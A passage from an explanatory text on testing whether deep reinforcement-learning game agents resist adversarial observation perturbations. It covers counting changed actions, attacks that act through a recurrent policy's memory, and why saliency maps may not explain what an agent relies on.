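JamesBond also shows why the sixth check has to cover both return and actions. With a sparser attack, recomputing the perturbation at every state reduced the score by only 0.098 on the same scale. Computing it once, at a random state, and applying it throughout another game reduced the score by 0.612. Korkmaz found that the recomputed perturbations led to different actions in different states, while the fixed one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

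If actions change but the return doesn't, the policy is easy to mislead and the forced actions happen to be harmless. The tester should then choose better targets before calling the policy robust. If neither changes, and the earlier checks found no working attack, the evidence for robustness is about as strong as testing can provide. If the return drops but the actions don't change, the cause is probably chance variation between episodes or, in a policy with memory, an error in how the tester counted changed actions.

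To count changed actions, the tester should compare each action with the one the policy would have taken from the unaltered observation at the same step. Comparing with a separate, unattacked game doesn't work, because the two games diverge after the first changed action. Korkmaz found that in Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the attack also greatly changed the mix of actions the policy would have taken from the unaltered observations.

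### Policies with memory

JSMA was designed for feedforward networks, so all six checks need extra care with recurrent policies such as the StarCraft agents. At step t, an agent computes its Q-values from the current observation oₜ and a memory hₜ₋₁, then updates the memory to hₜ.

Holding hₜ₋₁ fixed gives the right derivative for the current decision but omits the effect on the next one, which, if the later observation stays the same, is

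∂Qₜ₊₁/∂oₜ = (∂Qₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) × (∂hₜ/∂oₜ)

This omission can make a fragile policy look robust. Suppose a policy's memory is a single number that starts at 0. Each step sets it to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times a feature x, and the target action's margin is −0.2 plus the new memory. Normally x is 0, and the attacker can raise it to at most 1. At the first step, raising x to 1 brings the margin only to −0.10, so even an exhaustive search of that observation finds no successful attack. If the attacker keeps x at 1, the margin is −0.01 at the second step and +0.07 at the third, so the policy takes the target action at the third step.

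If the policy has memory, a tester has to run the attack over whole episodes and save the memory state with each observation. Searching every sequence of changes is infeasible, because 1.8 million pair changes at each of three steps make about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Differentiating through several steps restores the term that a single-step gradient leaves out, but the attacker then has to predict later observations, which depend on the actions taken.

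To detect lasting effects on the policy's memory, the tester can run a second copy of the policy that receives only the unaltered observations. If the two copies still choose different actions after the attack stops, the attack has altered the first copy's memory. The second copy is also the right reference for counting changed actions, because the attacked copy may choose wrongly even from an unaltered observation once its memory is corrupted.

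### What the selected features do not explain

A successful attack shows that changing certain features by certain amounts switches the action, but it doesn't explain the policy. Those features may not be the ones that matter most to the policy, since JSMA can pass over a more effective feature because of alignment. The attack also doesn't show what the policy uses them for.

Atrey and colleagues found in a review that researchers rarely tested their explanations, and they ran such tests on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's position, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. They fixed the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The changes in reward and in saliency were only weakly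 correlated, with coefficients between 0.041 and 0.274.

When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, saliency had almost no correlation with distance (between −0.063 and 0.039), even though the saliency maps had also seemed to show that the agent watched for nearby enemies.

A saliency attack changes only the observation, but a tester can also change the game itself and let it produce the new image. If an attack makes a StarCraft agent retreat by lowering a unit's health reading, a tester who wants to know whether low health normally causes retreat should lower the unit's actual health in the simulator and see what the agent does.
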